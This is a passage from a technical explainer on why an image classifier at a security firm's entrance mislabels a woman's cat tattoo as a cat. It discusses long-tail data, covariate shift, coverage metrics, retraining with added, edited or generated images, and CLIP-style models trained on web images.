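To work out how many images the firm would need for cat tattoos in particular, we have to assume a rate. Suppose that one pedestrian image in 200,000 shows a visible cat tattoo. (The rate is invented. It is much lower than the one in a thousand used earlier for animal tattoos of all kinds.) The chance that $n$ random images include none is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{200{,}000}\right)^n \approx e^{-n/200{,}000}.$$

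| Random pedestrian images | Expected cat tattoos | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.5 | 0.61 |
| 600,000 | 3 | 0.05 |
| 1 million | 5 | 0.007 |
| 20 million | 100 | practically zero |

A developer with 100,000 random images will probably have no cat tattoos. A million images will almost certainly include at least one, but the expected number is five, well short of the rule-of-thumb 30. To get 100 examples, the developer would need to collect 20 million random images and have them labeled.

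A camera at an entrance that 2,000 people use every day would record a cat tattoo about once in 100 days. A firm with a thousand such cameras would record about ten a day. So an input can be too rare to show up in a large training set and still cause errors daily.

You could find 100 cat tattoos in an afternoon if you searched for them by name, which is much easier than photographing 20 million pedestrians. Hendrycks and colleagues collected images for ImageNet-R in much the same way. (The next section covers how much such pictures help.) But someone has to think of tattoos before searching for them.

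### The long tail

Covering one rare kind can take only an afternoon, but there are many rare kinds. People carry cellos, wear horse masks, push other people in shopping trolleys and dress up as bananas. Researchers call this a long tail, in which a few kinds are common and very many are rare. Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) describes long tails as typical of modern object-recognition datasets, which often roughly follow Zipf's law.

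Under Zipf's law, the second most common kind is half as frequent as the most common, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. If a million kinds followed it exactly, the most common would make up 7% of all images and the rarest about one in 14 million. Kinds rarer than the cat tattoo, at one in 200,000, would together make up about 30% of all images.

With 100,000 random images from this population, the missing mass is about 31%. With a million it is still 15%, so ten times the labelling only about halves it. With ten million it is 2.6%. Real populations will differ, and many of these rare kinds would cause no trouble, but covering a long tail by collecting images at random clearly takes a lot of labelling.

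A classifier's accuracy also depends on how it handles kinds of image it has seen only once. By the Good-Turing argument, about 150,000 of the million images in this example are the only one of their kind. Feldman argues that a classifier needs to memorise the labels of such images to get close to the best possible accuracy. By memorising he means, roughly, that the classifier gives an image its label after training on it but probably wouldn't have done so otherwise. Memorising helps because a kind seen once may well come up again. A method that treated every such image as a fluke would lose accuracy on each of these kinds, and in a long tail those losses add up.

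Memorising one-off images has a drawback, since some are mislabelled. *SoK* (2023) explains that, during training, these look statistically the same as useful examples of rare kinds. If the only cat tattoo in the training set is labelled "person", the training procedure cannot distinguish a useful rare example from an annotator's mistake.

Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) warn that a combination appearing only once in the training data may not be enough to influence a model. Software testers need to try a combination only once, because a faulty program fails whenever the triggering combination occurs, but a trained model depends on how often the combination appeared in its data. Their warning doesn't really contradict Feldman, whose claim is about what the best possible accuracy requires, not what every method achieves. The 2025 pilot study also used classical algorithms on a single dataset,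 and large neural networks are much better at memorising.

Feldman's theory has experimental support in image classification, according to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), though the survey also says it is unclear how far the theoretical settings carry over to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised rare examples can also help with new combinations of rare features. If so, a few training images of dogs on skin and many of cats on shirts might together help a classifier recognise a cat on skin.

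### Gaps within and beyond the training range

Whether that is likely depends partly on where the gap lies. Seth Herd, who used to work in a laboratory that trained networks to recognise everyday objects, explains this with forks in *Broadening the training set for alignment*. (The essay is about training AI systems to make ethical judgements, and the forks are an analogy.)

Herd pictures the training data as an island. If a network trains only on forks with three or five tines, a fork with four tines lies in a lake, surrounded by training examples that all have more or fewer tines. If it trains on forks with three, four or five tines, a fork with two or six lies in a bay, because its material, shape and lighting are familiar but its number of tines is outside the range. A two-tined wooden fork, seen from below through a glass table against the light, is far out to sea.

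Herd expects a network that has learned really well to classify inputs in the lake correctly, because it will have learned that a fork needs tines and a handle. He thinks networks are quite likely to misclassify inputs in the bay, and points out that people, too, might wonder whether a thing with six tines is a fork. Herd worked with such networks, but his essay gives no error rates for the forks.

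Distance from the camera works much like tines. If the firm has pictures of people at two metres and at ten, a woman at five metres is in a lake, between distances the data covers, and one at 60 metres is beyond the range. Surfaces have no such order, and skin isn't halfway between a shirt and a poster. Still, the cat tattoo missing from the firm's table is somewhat like a lake, because the training set contains pictures of cats on other surfaces and other pictures on skin, but no pictures of cats on skin. A firm with no tattoos in its data has a worse problem, since none of its training images show a picture on skin.

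For the same reason, which values a training set includes matters as much as how many images it has. For example, adding ten thousand images of three-tined forks does not help a classifier recognize a fork with six tines.

### Where the training data have no support

One might hope for a theorem that says when a classifier can safely fill a gap. The results so far are mostly discouraging. The support of a distribution is, roughly, the set of inputs that it can produce. When the camera's distribution $Q$ has the same support as the training distribution $P$, there is a standard way to correct for different frequencies, which is to weight each training image by how much more often it occurs at the camera:

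$$R_Q(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[f(x) \neq y]\right].$$

Here $q(x)$ and $p(x)$ are the probabilities of image $x$ under $Q$ and $P$, the correct label is the same under both, and the bracketed indicator is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Suppose the firm installs a camera at the door of a tattoo studio, where one visitor in 200 has a visible cat tattoo. The rate in training was one in 200,000, so each tattoo image gets a weight of 1,000. A training set of a million images contains about five such images, which must represent every cat tattoo the camera sees. If two of the five are blurred, the result will be poor.

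If $p(x)$ is zero, the weight is undefined, and no weight could make up for the missing examples. The method therefore doesn't apply when the training data fail to cover the inputs met in use, which is typical of high-dimensional problems such as image classification (*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, 2019).

What can still be said is how much the gap could cost. Let $U$ be the set of inputs that the training distribution never produces. Then

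$$R_Q(f) \le \Pr_Q[f(x) \neq y \text{ and } x \notin U] + \Pr_Q[x \in U].$$

If one in a thousand images at the entrance falls in $U$, the gap adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the average error, but all of the additional errors may be on images of people with tattoos.

A classifier can also be wrong about inputs surrounded by training examples. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) give an example in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*. Twelve points on a line are numbered 0 to 11. The odd points are training data labelled "no", and the even points are test data whose correct label is "yes". The classifier must choose a cut-off and answer "yes" to its left and "no" to its right. Any cut-off that fits the training data lies at or before point 1, so the classifier gets points 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 wrong, which are all the test points that lie between two training points.

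The correct label of each point never changes, so this is covariate shift. Packing more points closer together makes the training and test distributions as similar as you like by a standard measure of distance, but the classifier still fails. It also fails if each even point has a tiny chance of appearing in training. The supports then match, but a training set of ordinary size won't contain those points, just as 100,000 pedestrian images probably won't contain a cat tattoo.

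Ben-David and colleagues also prove, more generally, that assuming covariate shift isn't enough for any method to learn reliably without labelled examples from the place of use. This is true even when the two distributions are close, or when some simple rule would do well on both. Ben-David and Urner (2012) add in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that a guarantee is possible under very strong assumptions, and that most of the images it requires can be unlabelled, which makes them cheaper. But the number of images required keeps growing with the number of possible inputs, and there are $10^{362{,}500}$ possible images.

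These are worst-case results, and *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (2018) argues that people have read too much into them. It claims that the hard cases come from a construction that has no bearing on tasks that would be learnable without a shift. Ben-David and colleagues themselves say that learning in one setting and applying the result in another clearly works in practice. Real images are far more orderly than alternating points on a line, and two photographs that look almost the same should usually get the same label.

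So when a classifier correctly labels a kind of image missing from its training set, it succeeds because images with similar learned features happen to share a label in that case. This pattern is less reliable for cat tattoos, because the nearest training examples may be photos of cats in people's arms, whose label would be wrong for a tattoo.

### Attributes that nobody listed

Coverage measures apply only to the attributes that somebody thought to list, and Asudeh and colleagues leave that choice to a human expert. A firm could list weather, time of day, distance and number of people, collect 30 images of every combination, and correctly report full coverage without having any pictures of a tattoo. *M$^3$-Test* (2026), a study of how to test systems that answer questions about images, makes the same point about test suites: "The factorization determines the guarantee."

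Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a simulated vehicle that has driven in snow under cloudy skies and in dry weather under sunny skies, but never in snow under sunny skies. A coverage tool detects that gap because weather and sky are both on its list. Even if a gun detector's developers listed a hundred types of firearm and every sort of lighting and angle, the tool would not flag a lack of crisps in the training images, because crisps would not be on the list.

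Somebody has to sort the firm's images into kinds before the Good-Turing estimate can be calculated, though nobody has to list the missing kinds. If the annotators' form has no box for tattoos, they will label a woman with a cat tattooed on her forearm "pedestrian, daytime, near". That kind already has thousands of examples, so the estimated missing mass doesn't change.

Some researchers have a network compute the attributes instead. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023) reports that features learned this way make coverage a better guide to classification errors. This spares people from writing the list, but the features also come from training data. If a cat tattoo and a live cat produce similar features, the tool will treat the first cat tattoo as something the training set already covers.

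## What happens when the missing examples are added?

Once the security firm knows that its training set contains no images of tattooed people, it can collect some, label them "person" and retrain the classifier. This usually helps with inputs that closely resemble the new examples. It may do little for other depictions, and it can introduce new mistakes.

### Repairing the tattoo error

No published experiment seems to have tried exactly this repair, but its steps are standard. Suppose the firm collects 1,000 photographs of people with visible animal tattoos, a few from its own cameras and most from the web. It sets aside 200 for testing and makes sure nobody appears in both the training and test sets, because the classifier could otherwise pass the test by recognising a particular arm. It crops the photographs the way its software crops video, including some close views of forearms, and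 labels every crop "person".

The firm then continues training from the classifier's current weights, using a mixture of old and new images. It needs the old ones because every new image is labeled "person", and a network trained only on those could bring the loss close to zero by outputting "person" for every image.

Testing only on the 200 held-out tattoos wouldn't show what the classifier had learned, so the firm needs several tests.

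| Test images | Right answer | What a failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| New tattoos on new people | Person | The classifier memorised particular arms or designs |
| People with cats printed on their shirts | Person | It learned about ink on skin, but not about pictures in general |
| Cat posters with nobody in the frame | None of the four labels | It learned that a flat cat means "person" |
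| Real cats | Cat | It now distrusts cat features even when the cat is real |
| Ordinary people, dogs and vehicles | As before | The repair damaged something unrelated |

The posters matter because every flat picture of a cat in the new images was labelled "person". A classifier that learned this pattern as a rule might count a cat painted on the side of a van as a pedestrian. Adding some vans with cats painted on them, labelled "vehicle", would make the rule fail during training.

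The test on real cats should include cats in people's arms. The old training set presumably labels these "cat", although they look much like the new tattoo crops. If the classifier learns to output "person" whenever a cat appears next to bare skin, it will label the tattoos correctly but mislabel the held cats. A firm that counts people may prefer the label "person" for both, in which case it should relabel the old images before retraining.

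### Labelling the depiction

The firm could instead ask annotators two questions about each animal: what it is, and whether it is a depiction. Open Images already records both. The network then needs a second output, $q(d \mid x)$, which is the probability it gives to the correct answer to the depiction question, and training minimises

$$-\ln p(y \mid x) - \lambda \ln q(d \mid x),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the second question counts. Features that separate ink from fur now lower the loss, which they didn't do before.

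This works best with a detector, because the woman and the tattoo can have separate boxes. Annotators label her "person" and the tattoo "cat, depiction", and the firm's software discards depicted animals. They can label pictures on shirts, posters and vans the same way, without having to label a poster "person".

A simpler design detects people first. Annotators draw a box around every visible person, even if only an arm is in the frame, and leave tattoos unmarked. The software counts each box as a person and ignores any cat inside it, so it doesn't have to tell a tattoo from a cat in somebody's arms unless the firm also wants to count cats.

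If the detector misses the person, however, the tattoo can still cause an error, and person detectors also fail on some kinds of images. In *VISLIX* (2025), three experts examined a person detector and identified eight kinds of scenes in which it did badly, including those with infants or people inside vehicles. They retrieved training images that resembled those scenes and trained the detector on them for one more pass. Its mean average precision rose from 75.4 to 78.8 or 78.5, depending on how the software measured resemblance.

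### How far a repair spreads

The firm also wants training on tattoo images to improve the classifier's accuracy on printed shirts. The best evidence on this kind of transfer comes from distorted photographs, which are easy to produce in large numbers.

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained networks like ResNet-50 to sort photographs into 16 everyday categories, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. They trained one network on photographs with uniform noise, which changes every pixel by a random amount, and another on photographs with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. The first network did better than people on uniform noise. But each network's accuracy was close to chance on the noise the other was trained on, although the two kinds look much alike to a person.

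Training on more kinds of distortion didn't solve this. A single network could learn to handle eight conditions at once, but when the researchers left one of the two kinds of noise out of training, accuracy on that kind was only 11–14%, compared with above 70% for a network trained on it.

However, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, found that repairs do spread to similar cases. They studied augmentation, which means adding altered copies of training images under the original labels. In one experiment, networks trained on shifted or rotated copies handled motion blur much better than networks trained on recoloured ones, even though no training image had motion blur. The method overlaid several copies of an image, and overlaid shifted copies look blurred.

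To measure similarity, they computed the average change that an alteration $t$ makes to a network's last features, written $f(t)$. If $A$ is the set of alterations used in training and $\bar f(c)$ is the average change made by a test distortion $c$, the distance between them is

$$d(A, c) = \min_{a \in A} \lVert f(a) - \bar f(c) \rVert.$$

Mintun and colleagues trained classifiers on images changed by each of the 512 possible combinations of nine basic alterations, then tested them on 15 distortions. They measured the distance from each distortion to only the closest training alteration. For 12 of the 15 distortions, a smaller distance went with a lower error rate fairly reliably (a rank correlation above 0.6).

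A small share of similar examples was enough to keep the error low. When classifiers were trained on a mixture of images with motion blur and images with impulse noise, which scatters extreme pixels over the image, their error on impulse noise rose only when the noisy share fell almost to zero. This is encouraging for a firm adding 1,000 tattoo images to a million others, although 0.1% may be a smaller share than any tested.

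They then built a new set of ten distortions, chosen to be unlike those in the standard benchmark. The two sets were about equally hard for an ordinary ResNet-50, with error rates of 58.1% on the standard set and 57.7% on the new one. The table gives the improvement over that network in percentage points.

| Augmentation method | Standard distortions | Unlike distortions |
|---|---|---|
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 8.8 | 1.1 |
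| AugMix (overlaid mixtures of common alterations) | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| AutoAugment (alterations chosen by a search program) | 3.1 | 2.0 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix looked equally good on the standard benchmark, but most of Patch Gaussian's advantage disappeared on the new one. Mintun and colleagues suggest that broader methods do better because at least one of their alterations is likely to resemble a new distortion. Adding alterations unlike the new distortion usually did little harm as long as a similar one was also present. Augmentation is still a leading way to make classifiers withstand distortion, according to *Suppress and Diversify* (2026).

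The two studies are consistent if similarity depends on the network's features rather than on how images look to people. Even feature distance is an imperfect measure, because one of the new kinds of noise was far from the standard ones, yet every augmentation method helped with it.

By analogy with noise and blur, training on pictures of cat tattoos should help most with dog tattoos, which are also ink on skin, and less with shirts and posters. If so, the firm would do better to collect 200 examples of each of five kinds of depiction than 1,000 tattoos. The analogy is imperfect because noise and blur affect a whole image without changing what it shows, while a tattoo adds a second recognisable thing.

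### Edited and generated images

Some depictions are hard to find, so the firm might consider making them. In *SafeFix*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repair a classifier by editing its training images. Their software first sorts the validation images (labelled images held back from training) by attributes such as hair colour. It then flags any attribute value that is rare, for example in under 5% of images, and on which the classifier's accuracy is well below average. If 3% of the people in the validation images have red hair and the classifier is right for 60% of them, compared with 85% overall, the software flags red hair.

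An image generator then gives red hair to people in other training photographs without changing the rest of the picture or the correct label. A second model checks that the hair is red and the label still fits, and the software discards images that fail. Finally, the classifier trains on the original and edited images together. Xu and colleagues tested this on whether people in photographs wear lipstick and on ten kinds of household and outdoor objects. They report significantly fewer errors on the rare groups and no new errors elsewhere.

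For the entrance, the generator would add cat tattoos to the forearms of pedestrians in existing images. An advantage over using photographs from the web is that the lens, lighting and doorway stay the same and only the tattoo changes. But the checking model would have to recognise that a tattooed arm still belongs to a person.

Generators don't always follow instructions. In an example from Xu and colleagues, standard generators asked for a sad, darker-skinned woman with red hair often produce a man with black hair. *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification* (2025) reports that a generator asked for waterbirds on land often added water, even when instructed not to. This is presumably because its training photographs mostly showed waterbirds near water. A generator asked for a cat on an arm might likewise produce a real cat, and the firm would then be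 training its classifier to label real cats as people.

Real photographs, when they exist, may be better to add than generated images. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024) compared images generated by Stable Diffusion with relevant photographs retrieved from that model's training data. The photographs produced better classifiers, and on ImageNet the generated images sometimes lowered accuracy when the photographs raised it. The study used a 2022 generator, and newer ones may do better.

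Another method uses software to edit an image until the classifier changes its answer. A teacher, who may be a person or another model, then decides whether the correct answer has changed too. If adding a few whiskers to a sleeve changed the classifier's answer from "person" to "cat", the teacher would label the edited image "person", and it would go into the training set. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) reports that this method beat other repair methods on five datasets, without anyone having to identify the shortcut in advance.

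The method depends heavily on the edits, and *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) identifies their speed and quality as the main limits so far. An edit can also change the classifier's answer through a faint pattern unrelated to the image's content, and *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) argues that training on such an edit teaches the network nothing.

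### When added data make things worse

Images from a new source can give the network a new shortcut. In *When More is Less* (2023), Compton, Zhang and colleagues trained networks to detect disease in chest X-rays from one of four hospital datasets, then added a second dataset and trained again. They tested 12 ordered pairs of datasets with nine labels each, or 108 combinations. They divided the test X-rays into four groups, by hospital and by whether the disease was present, and recorded the accuracy of the worst group. Adding the second hospital's data lowered this accuracy in 47 combinations (43%), even though two of the four groups came from that hospital.

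Disease rates differed between hospitals, so a network could improve its guesses by recognising which hospital an X-ray came from. Pneumonia, for example, appeared in 6.8% of the X-rays in one dataset and 1.3% in another. Recognising the hospital was easy because images from different hospitals differ in ways unrelated to disease. A network could tell some of the hospitals apart with 99.6% accuracy from a patch of 8 by 8 pixels. In 37 of the 47 harmful cases, accuracy rose on X-rays where a guess based on the hospital would be right and fell on those where it would be wrong.

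The firm's web photographs carry the same risk. They are probably sharper and more colourful than its security video, and all of them are labelled "person". The network could learn to label any sharp image "person", and it would then make more mistakes once the firm installed a better camera. To avoid this, the firm should also collect web photographs of cats, dogs, vehicles and untattooed people, in roughly the proportions of its old data.

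Compton and colleagues balanced the X-ray data in this way, removing healthy X-rays until both hospitals had the same share of disease. This improved results in 45 of the 47 cases where adding the second hospital's data had hurt, but in only 33 of them did the classifier do better than one trained on the first hospital alone. In 26 of the 61 cases where the extra data had helped, balancing reduced the benefit, probably because it discarded data.

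Labels from different sources can also conflict. Suppose the old training set contains 200 cat tattoos and prints labelled "cat", and the firm adds 100 similar ones labelled "person". If the network can't tell the two groups apart, it minimises the loss by giving "person" a probability of

$$\frac{100}{100 + 200} = 0.33,$$

so its answer is still "cat". The firm could add more examples until "person" wins, but correcting the 200 old labels would be cheaper and would remove the contradiction.

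Even correctly labelled examples can hurt if they are too different from the images that matter most. De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2022), in *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data*, explain this with two classes of points on a line and a classifier that places a cut-off halfway between the class averages. It has $n$ examples from the place of use and $m$ from elsewhere, and those from elsewhere lie a distance $\Delta$ too far to the right. If the points in each class have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the cut-off's expected squared error is

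$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n+m} + \left(\frac{m\Delta}{n+m}\right)^2.$$

The first term shrinks as examples are added, because an average over more examples varies less. The second grows because the foreign examples shift the cut-off to the right. With $\sigma = 10$, $\Delta = 1.6$ and $n = 100$, adding 25 foreign examples lowers the error from 1.00 to 0.90, but adding 100 raises it to 1.14.

De Silva and colleagues found the same pattern in images. They trained a network to tell dogs, elephants and horses apart in photographs, using only ten photographs of each animal plus varying numbers of sketches. A few sketches lowered the error on photographs, but larger numbers raised it again. By contrast, adding more ImageNet pictures steadily improved a CIFAR-10 classifier, though less than the same number of extra CIFAR-10 pictures would have. The benefit of a few unlike examples also shrank as the number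 of ordinary ones grew, so a firm with a million images shouldn't expect adding tattoos to improve accuracy on its other labels.

A partial remedy is to weight the two kinds of example separately in the loss. Training then minimises $\alpha \hat e_t + (1-\alpha)\hat e_o$, where $\hat e_t$ is the average loss on examples from the place of use and $\hat e_o$ is the average loss on the others. In experiments by De Silva and colleagues, extra data no longer raised the error when $\alpha$ was well chosen. They consider this impractical for most datasets because nobody knows which examples belong to which group. The firm does know, since it added the extra examples itself, but it would still need test images from its own cameras to choose $\alpha$.

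Adding data from similar sources also helps. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) found this in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, using records from 12 intensive-care units to predict which patients would die. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a patient who died had received a higher risk score than one who survived. For one hospital, the AUC was 0.842 with its own data, 0.855 after they added data from the three most similar hospitals, and 0.826 after they instead added data from the three least similar. They judged similarity by how easily a simple classifier could tell two hospitals' records apart. Comparing the hospitals' patients by age, race and sex did not predict which data would help.

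Adding data can raise average accuracy while lowering it for some people. At the same hospital, adding data from the three similar hospitals lowered accuracy for the worst-served group of patients from 75% to 50%, although Shen and colleagues think small samples probably explain this. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) also found that added data improved accuracy overall and for white patients at one hospital, while accuracy for Black patients and those in the "other" category sometimes fell significantly. These results come from patient records analysed with fairly simple models, so the numbers don't carry over to image classifiers.

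At the entrance, the repair is most likely to harm the majority, who have no tattoos. Suppose it corrects an error on every image with an animal tattoo, which is one image in a thousand, but raises the error rate on all other images from 2% to 2.2%. The overall error rate falls by 0.1 percentage points because of the tattoo images and rises by about 0.2 because of the others, so the classifier makes more mistakes than before. Testing the old and new classifiers on separate sets of 10,000 images could easily miss a change this small. The firm should run both on the same images and have people check those where the outputs differ.

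### Choosing examples from the system's mistakes

The firm could find new examples by labelling random images or by looking for images that the classifier got wrong. By the earlier estimate, the firm would have to label about 20 million random images to find 100 cat tattoos.

Suppose a thousand cameras record ten cat tattoos a day, and the classifier answers "cat" to all ten and to 1,990 other images. Reviewers who checked every "cat" answer would find 100 tattoos after 20,000 images, a thousandth of the number they would have to label if they picked images at random. Each tattoo would also correct a mistake the classifier makes, whereas most random images would show pedestrians it already labels correctly.

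One classifier in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025), trained on photographs of celebrities, did badly on blond men. Adding photographs of blond men raised both average and worst-group accuracy more than adding the same number of random photographs, and the worst group gained most. In *GH-ESD* (2025), a detector often missed bicycles partly hidden by a person. The researchers added no new images but gave existing images of this kind more weight in training. This improved scores for bicycles significantly more than retraining the detector on all bicycle images equally.

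The examples in each of these groups shared a feature that people could describe and search for. A collection of unrelated mistakes is less useful, which may be why training on most of ImageNet-A did not clearly help with the rest.

The bigger weakness is that somebody has to notice the mistake. If the cameras capture $N$ images, a share $q$ of them cause a certain error, and people review a share $r$ of those errors, the firm finds about $Nqr$ examples. Adding cameras raises $N$, but if $r$ is zero the firm still finds none of them.

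For the tattoo, $r$ may well be close to zero. A firm that reviews only low-confidence answers to save money would skip the tattooed arm, which has a confidence of 0.86. No one would complain about the error either, because a system that ignores animals does nothing when it mistakes a woman for a cat, whereas a false gun alert brings police and press coverage. The firm would therefore collect plenty of examples of false alarms and very few of people it had failed to count.

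Automatic searches for groups of errors can also miss problems with images that are rare or absent in the validation set. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) describes software that tags images with attributes, finds the combinations on which a classifier does worst, and picks new training images that match them. It skips combinations with fewer than ten images, because so few images reveal little about the classifier. It would therefore miss a problem with cat tattoos if the validation set had only three. Chen and colleagues also point out that earlier methods tend to overlook errors that don't occur in the validation set at all. Their software tries to predict such errors by changing the tags of known ones, and on some of the groups it predicted, classifiers' performance fell by as much as 64.6%. But it could predict the problem with cat tattoos only if it had proposed "tattoo" as a tag.

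The firm can catch some confident errors by reviewing a random sample of confident answers for each label. Checking one in a hundred "cat" answers would mean looking at 20 images a day and finding a tattoo about every ten days. The firm can also compare successive frames of the same object. If the label is "person" while the woman crosses the pavement and "cat" when she reaches for the door, at least one label is wrong, even if both had high confidence scores. This comparison costs the firm almost nothing, but it won't catch the error if a woman is labeled "cat" in every frame.

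## Do models trained on billions of web images still make the mistake?

The security firm could start from a model that someone else has trained on a large part of the web, instead of collecting the missing examples one kind at a time. People post pictures of their tattoos, printed shirts, posters and statues, so a tattooed arm is probably not unusual in the model's training data. Whether this prevents the mistake at the entrance depends on what the model learned from those pictures and which answers the firm allows.

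### Learning from captions

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is the best-known model of this type. To train it, Radford, Kim and colleagues collected 400 million images and their accompanying text from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). They looked for text containing any of 500,000 words and phrases, and kept at most 20,000 image-text pairs for each so that common subjects wouldn't crowd out the rest. Nobody labelled the images by hand. Later models of the same kind learned from billions of pairs.

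CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other turns a text into a list of the same length. The similarity of an image and a text is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction. Training takes 32,768 pairs at a time. Write $s_{ij}$ for the similarity of image $i$ and caption $j$. The loss for image $i$ is then

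$$-\ln \frac{e^{c\,s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{c\,s_{ij}}},$$

where $c$ is a scale factor that the model also learns, up to a limit of 100. This is the ordinary softmax loss, except that the labels are the 32,768 captions in the batch. A second loss does the same in the other direction, from captions to images, and training minimises the average of the two.

To use CLIP as a classifier, you write a caption for each label, such as "a photo of a cat", and pick the caption most similar to the image. You can change the list of labels by editing the captions, without the retraining an ordinary classifier needs. On ImageNet, CLIP matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images.

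Captions also change which features lower the loss. Suppose a batch contains a photo of a forearm captioned "my new cat tattoo" and a photo of a tabby captioned "our cat asleep on the sofa". Features that separate ink from fur help the model match each image to its caption, but they didn't lower the loss for a classifier trained without any images of tattoos.

The model can still choose only among the texts it receives. The table shows invented similarities for the close view of the woman's arm, with $c = 100$.

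| Text | Similarity | Probability with four texts | Probability with five texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 0.22 | 0.047 | 0.001 |
| A cat | 0.25 | 0.950 | 0.018 |
| A dog | 0.19 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| A vehicle | 0.15 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| A person with a cat tattoo | 0.29 | – | 0.981 |

If the firm types in only its four old labels, the model answers "cat" with a confidence of 0.95, even though its features identify the tattoo. When the firm adds the fifth text, the model classifies the picture correctly, and the firm's software can count that answer as a person. Somebody still has to think of tattoos, but can then add them by typing for a few seconds instead of collecting a thousand photographs.

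### How common depictions are on the web

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) measured how many web images are renditions, such as drawings, paintings and graphics. They used LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, which has about 200 million images once near-duplicates are removed. They labelled 19,000 of these by hand and used most of them to train classifiers that sorted the rest. At the strictest setting, 7.9% of the images, or about 16 million, were renditions. At a looser setting, 13.9% were. The corresponding figures for ImageNet were 0.4% and 1.2%.

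This exposure has made models much better at naming what pictures depict. Meyer, Kun and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Ways of Seeing*, tested two detectors on a series of lithographs in which Picasso drew a bull ever more abstractly. In 2021, a detector trained on COCO found a "cow" in only three of them. In 2023, GLIP, which was trained on images and text, labelled every one "bull". On a collection of people in artworks, GLIP had an average precision of 0.56, compared with 0.36 and 0.44 in two other recent studies.

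This helps visitors explore a museum's paintings, as Meyer and colleagues wanted, but the security firm would prefer a detector that ignores the cat in a tattoo.

### Where the robustness comes from

CLIP loses less accuracy than older networks on many kinds of unusual photograph, and researchers disagree about why. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes: the number of training images, the kind of images, learning from language, the wording of the label texts, and the loss function.

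To compare networks fairly, they used a measure called effective robustness. A network that does better on ordinary photographs usually does better on unusual ones too, so they first fitted a curve $\beta$ that predicts the second accuracy from the first for networks trained on ImageNet. The effective robustness of a new network $f$ is what it achieves beyond that prediction:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{unusual}}(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f)).$$

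Most ImageNet networks lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a second test set built by repeating ImageNet's collection process, and CLIP loses about 6. If both score 75% on ImageNet, CLIP scores about 6 points higher on ImageNetV2, and that difference is its effective robustness.

To isolate the effect of language, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet images. They trained CLIP on the images and this text, and an ordinary classifier on the same images and their labels. The two models had about the same effective robustness, and both had much less of it than OpenAI's CLIP.

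Fang and colleagues then took a collection of 15 million varied Flickr images already known to produce robust CLIP models. They trained one network on the images alone, then finished training it as an ordinary classifier, using labels they got by searching the captions for class names. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the unusual test sets. A CLIP model trained on the same collection scored 37.9% and 19.9%. Changing the wording of the label texts made no real difference to robustness, nor did using CLIP-like losses on ImageNet. Earlier work had already ruled out the number of images alone as the explanation. The remaining explanation was the kind of images, but Fang and colleagues didn't establish which of their properties helped.

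CLIP's robustness might have come from training on near-copies of the test images. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested this by removing the training images that most resembled the test sets. Models trained on the remaining images lost little accuracy and were still far more robust than comparable ImageNet networks.

But Mayilvahanan and colleagues later found that at least 6.4% of the images left after that clean-up were renditions. A model that has never trained on a copy of a particular sketch may still have trained on millions of other sketches. To remove renditions altogether, they used classifiers to pick out 57 million images that were almost certainly natural photographs, and trained a CLIP model on those alone. For comparison, they trained one model on 57 million random images from the same source and another on the set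 of photographs with 13 million of them replaced by renditions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over several test sets of each kind.

| Training images (57 million each) | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 36.9 | 22.0 |
| Random web images | 37.6 | 40.7 |
| Photographs and 13 million renditions | 37.3 | 40.5 |

Accuracy on renditions fell by almost half when the training set contained none, while accuracy on photographs hardly changed. The photographs-only model's score on renditions dropped to 17.8% when stray photographs were also removed from the test sets. The relative loss was about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, so there is little sign that more photographs alone would prevent it.

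This fits the results of Fang and colleagues and makes them more specific. CLIP does well on drawings largely because it has trained on drawings. But Mayilvahanan and colleagues also found that a model trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on them, so a network evidently learns something from photographs that carries over to drawings.

Tattoos don't fit cleanly into either group. A photograph of a cat tattoo shows real skin and a drawn cat, and the labelling rules put photographs with large stylised elements in a third group, "ambiguous". These results therefore don't show how much CLIP's handling of tattoos depends on having trained on them, though such training very likely matters.

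### Common and rare concepts

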